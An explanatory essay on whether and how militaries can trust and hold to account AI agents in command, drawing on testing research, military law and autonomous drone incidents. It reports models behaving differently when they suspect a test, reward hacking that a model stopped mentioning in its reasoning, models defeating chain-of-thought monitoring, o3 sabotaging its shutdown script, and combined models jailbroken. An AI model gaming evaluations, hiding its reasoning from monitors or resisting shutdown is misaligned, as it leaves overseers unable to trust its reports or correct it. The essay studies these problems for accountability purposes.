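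A captain also has a reputation to lose. One false report can end a career, and the captain expects to serve with the same people again. An agent has nothing comparable at stake. Its developer does, but a company with millions of users may barely notice a failure that affects one brigade. Something like concern for reputation occasionally appears in a model's reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's model reasoning that it should not hijack a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That concern can restrain a model only where it expects researchers to be looking.

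### Uneven abilities

In people, abilities also tend to go together, so an officer who can plan a river crossing can nearly always read a map. Agents are less predictable. In War on the Rocks, Nichols cites a model that METR found had succeeded at a thirty-hour task but failed a ten-second one.

METR rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length.

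Suppose that the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success on each run of a task with mixed results, and that success at one task tells us nothing about another. If the agent succeeds at one task six times out of six, a commander can be 99 per cent sure that it will succeed a seventh time. The chance that it will manage a different task of the same length is still only 50 per cent. This overstates the difference, because success at one task surely does predict success at similar tasks to some extent. Even so, a commander who repeats a task learns mostly about that task, and it would be better to use the six runs on six different tasks.

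The horizon is also uncertain for strong models, because they solve so many of the available tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work but remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

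This pattern helps a commander somewhat, because it shows roughly where the gaps are. Developers can train a model most easily where a computer can check the answer, so an agent at the ford will probably be better at working out how long forty vehicles take to cross than at deciding whether a farmer's warning about the current justifies waking the commander.

### Agents that suspect a test

All of this evidence comes from tests, and an agent may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Fable 5.2 did so when peralice told it that its environment was a benchmark.

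Models often raise the suspicion themselves. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a November study in which OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of runs of one test and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the sessions of real programming work that OpenAI examined. A model may write down the suspicion without acting on it, and thezvi finds evidence in both directions for Gemini 4 Argon, which is much more aware of tests than earlier Gemini models.

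If suspicion does change behaviour, a test can badly understate the risk. Suppose an agent fakes 2 per cent of its reports when it suspects a test and 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 70 per cent of test runs, the examiners will see it fake 4.4 per cent of reports. If it suspects a test in only 14 per cent of field runs, it will fake 8.9 per cent of reports in the field, about twice the rate the examiners saw.

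Soldiers also behave better when they know they are being inspected. But a commander lives alongside a unit for months, and few people can keep up a performance that long. Surprise inspections also work better on soldiers, who usually cannot tell that they are being tested. A model may be able to distinguish a simulated river from a real one by small details. Checking a random sample of an agent's real work avoids this problem, as long as the army can tolerate the agent's mistakes.

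### Many copies with the same faults

An army can run the same model in every company, so one fault can make them all fail together. Suppose that three companies look for separate crossings, each has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a given night, and the brigade needs only one to succeed. If the companies fail independently, all three will fail one night in a thousand. If they share a model whose faults always make them fail together, the brigade will be stuck one night in ten. Each company fails equally often in both cases, so testing one company's agent would not reveal the difference.

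Richard and colleagues warn that systems in a fleet built on one or two models can fail together in ways that testing a single system cannot show, and they recommend buying from several suppliers. Using several suppliers would help, though perhaps less than it seems, since different developers train their models on much of the same text. An enemy who finds a trick that works on one copy of a model can try it on all the others.

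Identical copies also have an advantage. Examiners can run one copy through ten thousand exercises and learn about all the others, which they could never do with captains. The developer can also correct a fault in every copy at once. But the copies stay alike only while they have the same memory and tools. An agent that has spent a month with one brigade has notes and habits that the tested copy lacked.

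### Asking the agent why

A commander who is unsure about a captain can ask for an explanation. Agents give explanations too, and many write out their reasoning before they act. These accounts are useful only if they reflect what determined the agents' actions.

In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61 per cent, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

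If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

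Commanders who punish bad news teach their officers to hide it, and training can do the same to an agent. A commander can stop punishing bad news, and over time officers may start to report it. With an agent, the army may not know what the developer penalised. Training agents on officers' ratings of their explanations could make the problem worse, because it would reward explanations that officers liked, whether or not they were accurate.

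Models leave things out of their written reasoning even without such a penalty. Exame describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about test answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Later research by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava suggests these figures are too harsh, because a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't name it.

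Written reasoning can also mislead its readers. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of GPT-6 Astra's conduct in a simulation. The reviewer missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained why or stated how many records were reviewed. The institute raised the possibility that models from one family share blind spots, but it could not try another developer's model because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

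An agent's reasoning is still useful evidence. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March that the leading models were poor at shaping their reasoning on request, which suggests that they would also struggle to hide something in it. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. So a commander can give an agent's reasoning more weight when the problem is hard enough that the agent needs to write out its reasoning to solve it. If the agent's actions alone would arouse suspicion, a good explanation should not be enough to dismiss it.

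### What testing can still support

Armies usually test and certify a new radio before relying on it, and they would like to do the same with agents. Richard and colleagues examined whether armies can. They screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then analysed each practice and identified eight underlying assumptions about the system being tested, all of which agents weaken.

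| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it | Narrower claims that testing might support |
|---|---|---|
| They can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance (three assumptions) | It devises its own actions, chooses its own sources and may gain new tools after certification | It is fit for one defined role; examiners can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer; a separate check stops the most dangerous actions |
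| It behaves consistently, old results stay valid and its objective stays fixed (three assumptions) | Small variations build up over many steps, its memory grows and it changes its own priorities | Examiners can tell a real change from normal variation, find its cause and make corrections reach everything the error affected |
| The parts behave in combination much as they did alone (one assumption) | Agents pass one another messages that nobody specified | Examiners can test the whole team, inspect its messages, trace its failures and detect new abilities or goals |
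| An operator can supervise it (one assumption) | It may act too fast, or change too much, for anyone to follow | Richard and colleagues leave this for later research |

One of their examples shows how the first assumption fails. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts behaviour into types would put both under "reassigning a unit" and might test only the first.

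Memory causes a different failure. An agent that maintains a picture of enemy ships passes it from one watch officer to the next, along with its own inferences, without marking which parts anyone has observed. This accumulated memory may change the agent's behaviour, but its software is still what the testers certified, so nothing triggers a new test. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system, feeding it a sample of the same live inputs, and measuring how much its behaviour differs from that of the agent in use.

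In one experiment, attackers tried to get harmful outputs from two models. Each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time, but the attackers succeeded 43 per cent of the time when they combined the two. Because the attackers chose the combination, the result does not estimate how often a staff of agents would go wrong. But it shows that testing each agent separately is not enough to certify the whole staff.

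Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe to command with". The ten narrower claims are more promising, but they depend on mostly new methods that nobody has validated in command. The review also infers most of the weaknesses from how agents and tests work, without testing any agents. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of those weaknesses.

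Most of these assumptions don't hold for captains either. Captains choose their own sources, remember what happened last month and have different ideas on different days. Armies certify them anyway, because commanders can use what they know about people to judge what certification doesn't cover. Agents vary too much for the methods that suit radios, and commanders know too little about them to judge them as they judge captains.

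That is a reason to value the separate check on dangerous actions most. If a device blocks all fire until an officer approves a target, the commander needs to know that the device works and that the agent cannot bypass it, which is much easier to establish than the agent's character. The check doesn't help with choosing a ford, where the commander can rely only on the agent's record in similar work. Richard and colleagues want such evidence to have an expiry date and a named owner.

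### Widening autonomy task by task

Army Cyber Command builds this kind of record. Ceder reports that people watch its agents do routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised. For now, people remain involved in all of the work, and the agents check in with their human team daily. Because the board judges each task separately, it does not have to assume that an agent that does one task well will also do others well.

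The command has a strong incentive to loosen supervision. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so if checking the work takes a tenth of that time, the officer needs more than twelve days to review what the agent produces in two.

A clean record is limited evidence of reliability. If an agent has done a task 300 times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 1 per cent (the usual 95 per cent upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials). That rate may be fine for sorting log files, but it is far too high for an agent that decides a thousand times a day which part of a network to shut down. The limit also holds only if future cases resemble past ones, and an intelligent enemy will try to make them different.

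While people check everything the agent does, its record also depends partly on their corrections. The board should therefore count how often reviewers had to correct the agent as well as how often the final result was right. That count is reliable only if the reviewers are attentive. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. The board could find out which is happening by planting a few errors in the work and seeing whether the reviewers catch them.

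After the board lets an agent work alone, it could still have people check a random 5 per cent of the tasks. If the agent fails once in a hundred tasks, the checkers will find a failure about once in every 2,000 tasks the agent does. This is slow, but the agent cannot easily tell which tasks they will check. The board should return the agent to full supervision, at least for a while, whenever it gets a new model, tool or network.

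Commanders sometimes give a lieutenant more freedom than the lieutenant's record justifies, hoping the lieutenant will grow into it. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and their usual example is parents who lend a teenager the car. It can work because people often want to deserve others' confidence. There is no good reason to expect this of an AI agent, so the board should wait until the evidence supports widening an agent's authority before doing so.

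## Who answers for what an agent does

If a captain shells a toll house with a family inside, the brigade commander will want to know why, and a court may too. The captain is answerable, meaning others can ask for a justification and blame or punish the captain if it is inadequate.

Captains know in advance that they will be questioned, so they have a reason to work out their answers before opening fire. This makes it safer for a commander to delegate to captains who are out of sight. Answerability also matters outside the army, because the family's relatives will want to know who decided to fire and why. An agent that made the same decision could produce a justification if asked, but it is less clear that anyone could blame or punish it.

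### Punishing an agent

An army can shut down an agent that has killed unlawfully, or ask the developer to retrain it. Whether either counts as punishment depends partly on what punishment is for.

One purpose of punishment is to stop the offender from doing it again. Shutting an agent down does this more reliably than prison, and retraining may remove the fault from every copy. Another purpose is deterrence, for which the evidence is mixed. Fable 5.2 cheats less when it knows it is being tested, so the prospect of being watched can affect a model's behaviour. But o3 usually sabotaged the script that was due to shut it down. Although the shutdown was not a penalty, the result suggests that a threatened agent might try to escape the penalty rather than avoid the offence.

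Many people also think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, doubts that anyone could hold even a very intelligent machine responsible, largely because he thinks only something that can suffer can be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could deserve blame, and that whether we should punish them depends on why we find it reasonable to punish people. If prevention were the only reason, retraining might be all the punishment a robot needed.

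But developers also retrain agents that have done nothing wrong, whenever they think they can improve them, and they would use much the same methods on an agent that had shot a prisoner. A court that treated innocent and guilty soldiers alike would not be punishing anyone. In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished between resenting people for what they did and regarding them as something to be managed, treated or trained. An army that has an agent retrained takes the second attitude.

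Suppose an army runs 400 copies of a model and one of them shoots a prisoner. Retraining all 400 is a sensible repair because they probably share the fault, but as a punishment it would be like jailing a whole regiment for one soldier's crime. If the army wants someone to answer for the prisoner's death, it will have to look for a person.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning in use, there may be no one who can answer for what it does. He called this a "responsibility gap". The machine's makers and users can no longer predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for it.

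Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. It does so for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because it mistook its target or misread its orders. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge.

1. People are to blame for a death only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
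2. When an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, its makers and its commander neither control nor foresee the choice.
3. So the makers and the commander are not to blame.
4. Nobody can justly blame the machine either.
5. So nobody is to blame.
6. A war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the sixth premise by arguing that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them. He also points out that the laws of war would restrain nobody if prosecutors could not identify who had broken them.

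The second premise is true of particular acts but often false of kinds of acts. Not knowing whom a tiger will bite does not excuse someone for letting it loose in a market. Likewise, a commander who knows that an agent sometimes attacks people who are surrendering is to blame for sending it where people may surrender, even though nobody could have predicted which column it would bomb.

Sparrow's defenders can narrow the claim to careful commanders. Suppose the agent had respected every surrender in ten thousand trials, and the commander had taken every reasonable precaution. If the agent then bombs the column, nobody has been careless. A captain who did the same could be tried for murder, but the agent's act is only a malfunction.

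I think that case is possible, but it does not get Sparrow all the way to his conclusion.

Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody can justly be blamed. He objects to weapons that by their nature make such deaths typical. If a commander orders an agent to attack a tank column and it does, the commander answers for the deaths in the column. The responsibility gap covers only deaths that nobody ordered and nobody could reasonably have expected.

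Such deaths might also be rarer than crimes by soldiers. Suppose that in one campaign captains would unlawfully kill ten prisoners, and courts would convict someone for four of the killings. If agents would kill only two, eight more prisoners would live, though nobody would be convicted and the two victims' families would have nobody to blame. Sparrow could answer that respect for an enemy doesn't depend on the number of deaths. But even under the captains, six families would have seen no conviction.

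### Putting the responsibility on people

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputed the second premise in 2019, arguing that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm without directing its every action, because the harm can depend on their orders. Similarly, a brigade commander controls whether a company crosses the river, even though the captain chooses the route. This reply is convincing when the agent does roughly what its orders made likely. It is less convincing for the bombed column, since the commander could have prevented that, like most accidents, only by not sending the agent at all.

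Hepworth and colleagues think the idea of a responsibility gap overlooks how armies work. People make a series of decisions before any such weapon goes into action, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They would hold the whole military unit to account through the rules and doctrine that already govern it. But a chain of decisions shows only that people helped to cause a death, and each of them may have acted reasonably.

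Even when people have clearly failed, the blame can be hard to place. During the American war with Iran in 2026, a missile attack on a school killed 175 people, most of them young girls. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report technology scholar Kevin Baker's view that old information led the Maven targeting system to the school, which had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. Baker blamed the people who had not updated a database and the people who had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. A unit can investigate such a failure, pay compensation and change its procedures, which may do more to prevent the next one than jailing an analyst. But people who expect to share the blame with hundreds of others may take less care.

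Kate Devitt, whose proposal Hepworth and colleagues summarise, would have people take responsibility before the system acts. Patients can sign advance care directives setting out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer speak for themselves. In an "advance control directive", a commander would similarly authorise a limited set of actions for an autonomous system across a range of situations. This makes it much easier to establish who approved what. Like any order, though, the directive cannot cover everything. Patients often name a relative to decide for them when theirs falls short, but an agent out of radio contact has nobody to ask. The directive could require it to hold fire in any situation not listed, but the agent would then lose much of its initiative.

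Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general who accepted this would have an excellent reason to insist on thorough testing. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. If the general had taken every precaution and was punished for the bombed column anyway, the families would see someone punished who was not at fault.

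### Command responsibility in law

International criminal law already punishes commanders for crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander liable when:

1. forces under the commander's effective control commit a crime that the court can try;
2. they do so because the commander failed to control them properly;
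3. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it;
4. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

If the subordinate is software, the first condition is not met. The court tries only human beings, and most of its crimes require intent and knowledge. When an agent shoots a prisoner, there may therefore be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The duty to refer the offender for prosecution also makes no sense when the offender is a program. Judges who wanted to stretch the article to cover agents would probably be cautious, because the Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

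Prosecutors could instead treat the agent as a weapon and charge the commander with the killing. That is straightforward if the commander wanted the prisoner dead. But a careless commander might escape conviction, because the Statute generally requires that the accused at least knew the result would follow in the ordinary course of events.

Suppose a commander sends an agent on a thousand missions, knowing that it has a 2 per cent chance of killing a prisoner on each. The commander can expect about twenty unlawful deaths, but can truthfully say before each mission that it will probably not cause any. A court would have to decide whether to consider the missions separately or together. With human soldiers, it could simply ask whether the commander should have known and did too little. Replacing soldiers with software could make it harder to convict the commander for the same deaths.

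National law fills part of this gap, and it matters more for the United States because the country has not joined the court. American military law punishes dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, neither of which requires a subordinate to be guilty of a crime.

### Law for agents without intentions

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a more general solution in 2024. Much of the law depends on what someone intended, and they argue that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents that have no intentions. Their proposal does not depend on whether an agent could have intentions in a philosophical sense. If liability still depended on intent, people could escape it by having software do what they would otherwise have hired someone to do.

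Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards instead. A court could ask whether the program's conduct met the standard of a reasonable person, or presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions. In some fields it could impose liability without fault. In every case, the people and companies that design and use the program would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin also hold that nobody should owe less care because they have replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

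That last principle would solve the problem with Article 28. A commander who sends agents to guard prisoners would have to take at least as much care as one who sends a platoon, and "should have known" would be enough for liability in both cases. Governments would have to write this into the law, since judges could hardly do it alone.

The proposal is harder to apply to a commander who took every precaution. Ayres and Balkin mainly discuss civil law, such as defamation and copyright, where a company may have to pay for harm that was not its fault. Criminal courts, which can imprison people, usually require fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof suggested in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons whether or not anyone had committed a crime. The families of the bombed soldiers would then receive compensation, and perhaps an official account of what happened, but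 would still have nobody to blame.

### Tools, dogs, children, employees and staff officers

Arguments about who should answer often turn on what people compare agents to.

| Model | Who answers | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, or the maker if it was defective | It keeps the blame on people | A rifle does not choose a target or reinterpret an order |
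| Working dog | The handler | A dog acts on its own without being guilty of anything | A dog cannot grasp why the brigade needs to cross |
| Child soldier | The adults who recruit and command the child | Something can choose to kill without being fit to punish | Recruitment wrongs the child, who may also grow up to be answerable |
| Hired agent in law | The employer, and usually the employee too | The employer pays even for some acts it forbade | Software has no money or job to lose |
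| Staff officer | The commander for the decision, the officer for the advice | It suits agents that only make recommendations | Nobody can reprimand the agent for bad advice |

Soldiers may come to treat agents like dogs whether or not the law does. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere. The soldiers think it has bonded with the sergeant, but it follows because a quirk in its reward function makes it favour familiar data. Soldiers who are fond of a machine may be slow to report its faults.

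*If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?* describes Sparrow's own comparison of robots to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not fully control, but whom we hesitate to hold responsible. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because adults can be held responsible under the law. The International Criminal Court cannot try anyone for acts committed before the age of 18, but it can convict adults who recruited children under 15. However, the recruiters' crime is using children at all, and using software is not in itself a crime.

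Employment law handles initiative better than the other models. Since the nineteenth century, English judges have distinguished an employee who makes a detour on the employer's business from one who goes off on "a frolic of his own". The employer normally pays for accidents on a detour but not on a frolic. The evacuation vehicle that went round a fallen tree was plainly on a detour. If it had driven off to attack a village, an army might try to call that a frolic and refuse to pay, leaving the victims with a claim against a vehicle that owns nothing. So the rule for agents should probably cover frolics too. American law also bars most claims arising from combat, so in practice the model offers little to victims of war.

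Comparing an agent to a staff officer is the most reassuring comparison, because a person still decides. But if an agent recommended 600 targets during a commander's ten-hour shift, the commander would have an average of one minute for each. The commander would be formally responsible for every strike, but could justify few of them to a court except by pointing to the agent's recommendation.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

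On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

Ukrainian officials and experts told the New York Times that software had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators said the unencrypted memory of the drone's computer held images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of target the drone would recognise. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The claim that it was autonomous is therefore plausible but rests on one side's account.

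The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that operators had directed the drone to that petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out a propane tank. The drone reportedly failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it arrived.

If the Ukrainian account is right, people made most of the decision. They chose the petrol station, and anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city can foresee that customers may die. The software selected only what to hit on arrival, although Meduza and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, both call the drone fully autonomous. Hitting a building on the way looks more like a guidance failure than a choice of target. Sparrow wrote that weapons which only find their own way to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those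 of other long-range weapons. This drone did slightly more than that, but it is a poor example of a responsibility gap.

A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If this one did not meet both conditions, attacking it deliberately was unlawful however the drone was guided. If it did, a court would have to ask whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. The International Criminal Court can try Russians for crimes committed in Ukraine, but in practice it would struggle to identify who launched the drone and get them to The Hague, as it would with an ordinary missile.

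An incident reported in June may come closer to Sparrow's case. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Ukrainian developer's claim that ten drones lost their communications link, found their own targets and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. If one of those soldiers had been trying to surrender, nobody would have chosen to kill him in particular, but whoever sent the drones could have foreseen that they might meet someone surrendering.

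### What governments propose

In June the US Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. Senator Mark Kelly had sought to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's text mainly follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons but includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The text would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

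Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines ultimate human responsibility only as an ability. A commander or operator must be able to understand the weapon's situation, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. The bill does not name anyone who must answer if the weapon kills unlawfully, and it creates no penalty. It also requires supervision only "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone designed without an antenna.

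A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff comes closer to making someone answerable. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, it would require the Pentagon to designate accountable commanders for any engagement involving such weapons. This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque, but the commanders would also have to keep control over the use of force.

The most useful part of Kelly's bill may be its register of incidents. The Pentagon would have to record every case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if the system never fired. The register would show how often agents misread intent in real operations, which laboratory tests cannot reveal. The bill models the register on aviation safety reporting, which gets honest reports partly by protecting the people who make them. Investigators would therefore have to keep the register fairly separate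 from any attempt to punish someone.

None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill in July, while the Senate's version stalled. Negotiators were still working on a compromise in late November, and both bills expire on 3 January 2027. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that, so the rules could well return.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the matter in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the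 two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance or what counts as a major operation. An earlier understanding, on nuclear weapons, was firmer. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that in November 2024 the White House and an official Chinese summary both recorded that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to keep control of decisions to use these weapons.

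Being involved in a decision is also much less than answering for it. The operators in Zaporizhzhia were involved, since they reportedly chose the petrol station. Because of that, and because one drone attack is hardly a major military operation, the Shenzhen understanding would probably have allowed the attack even if Russia had been a party.
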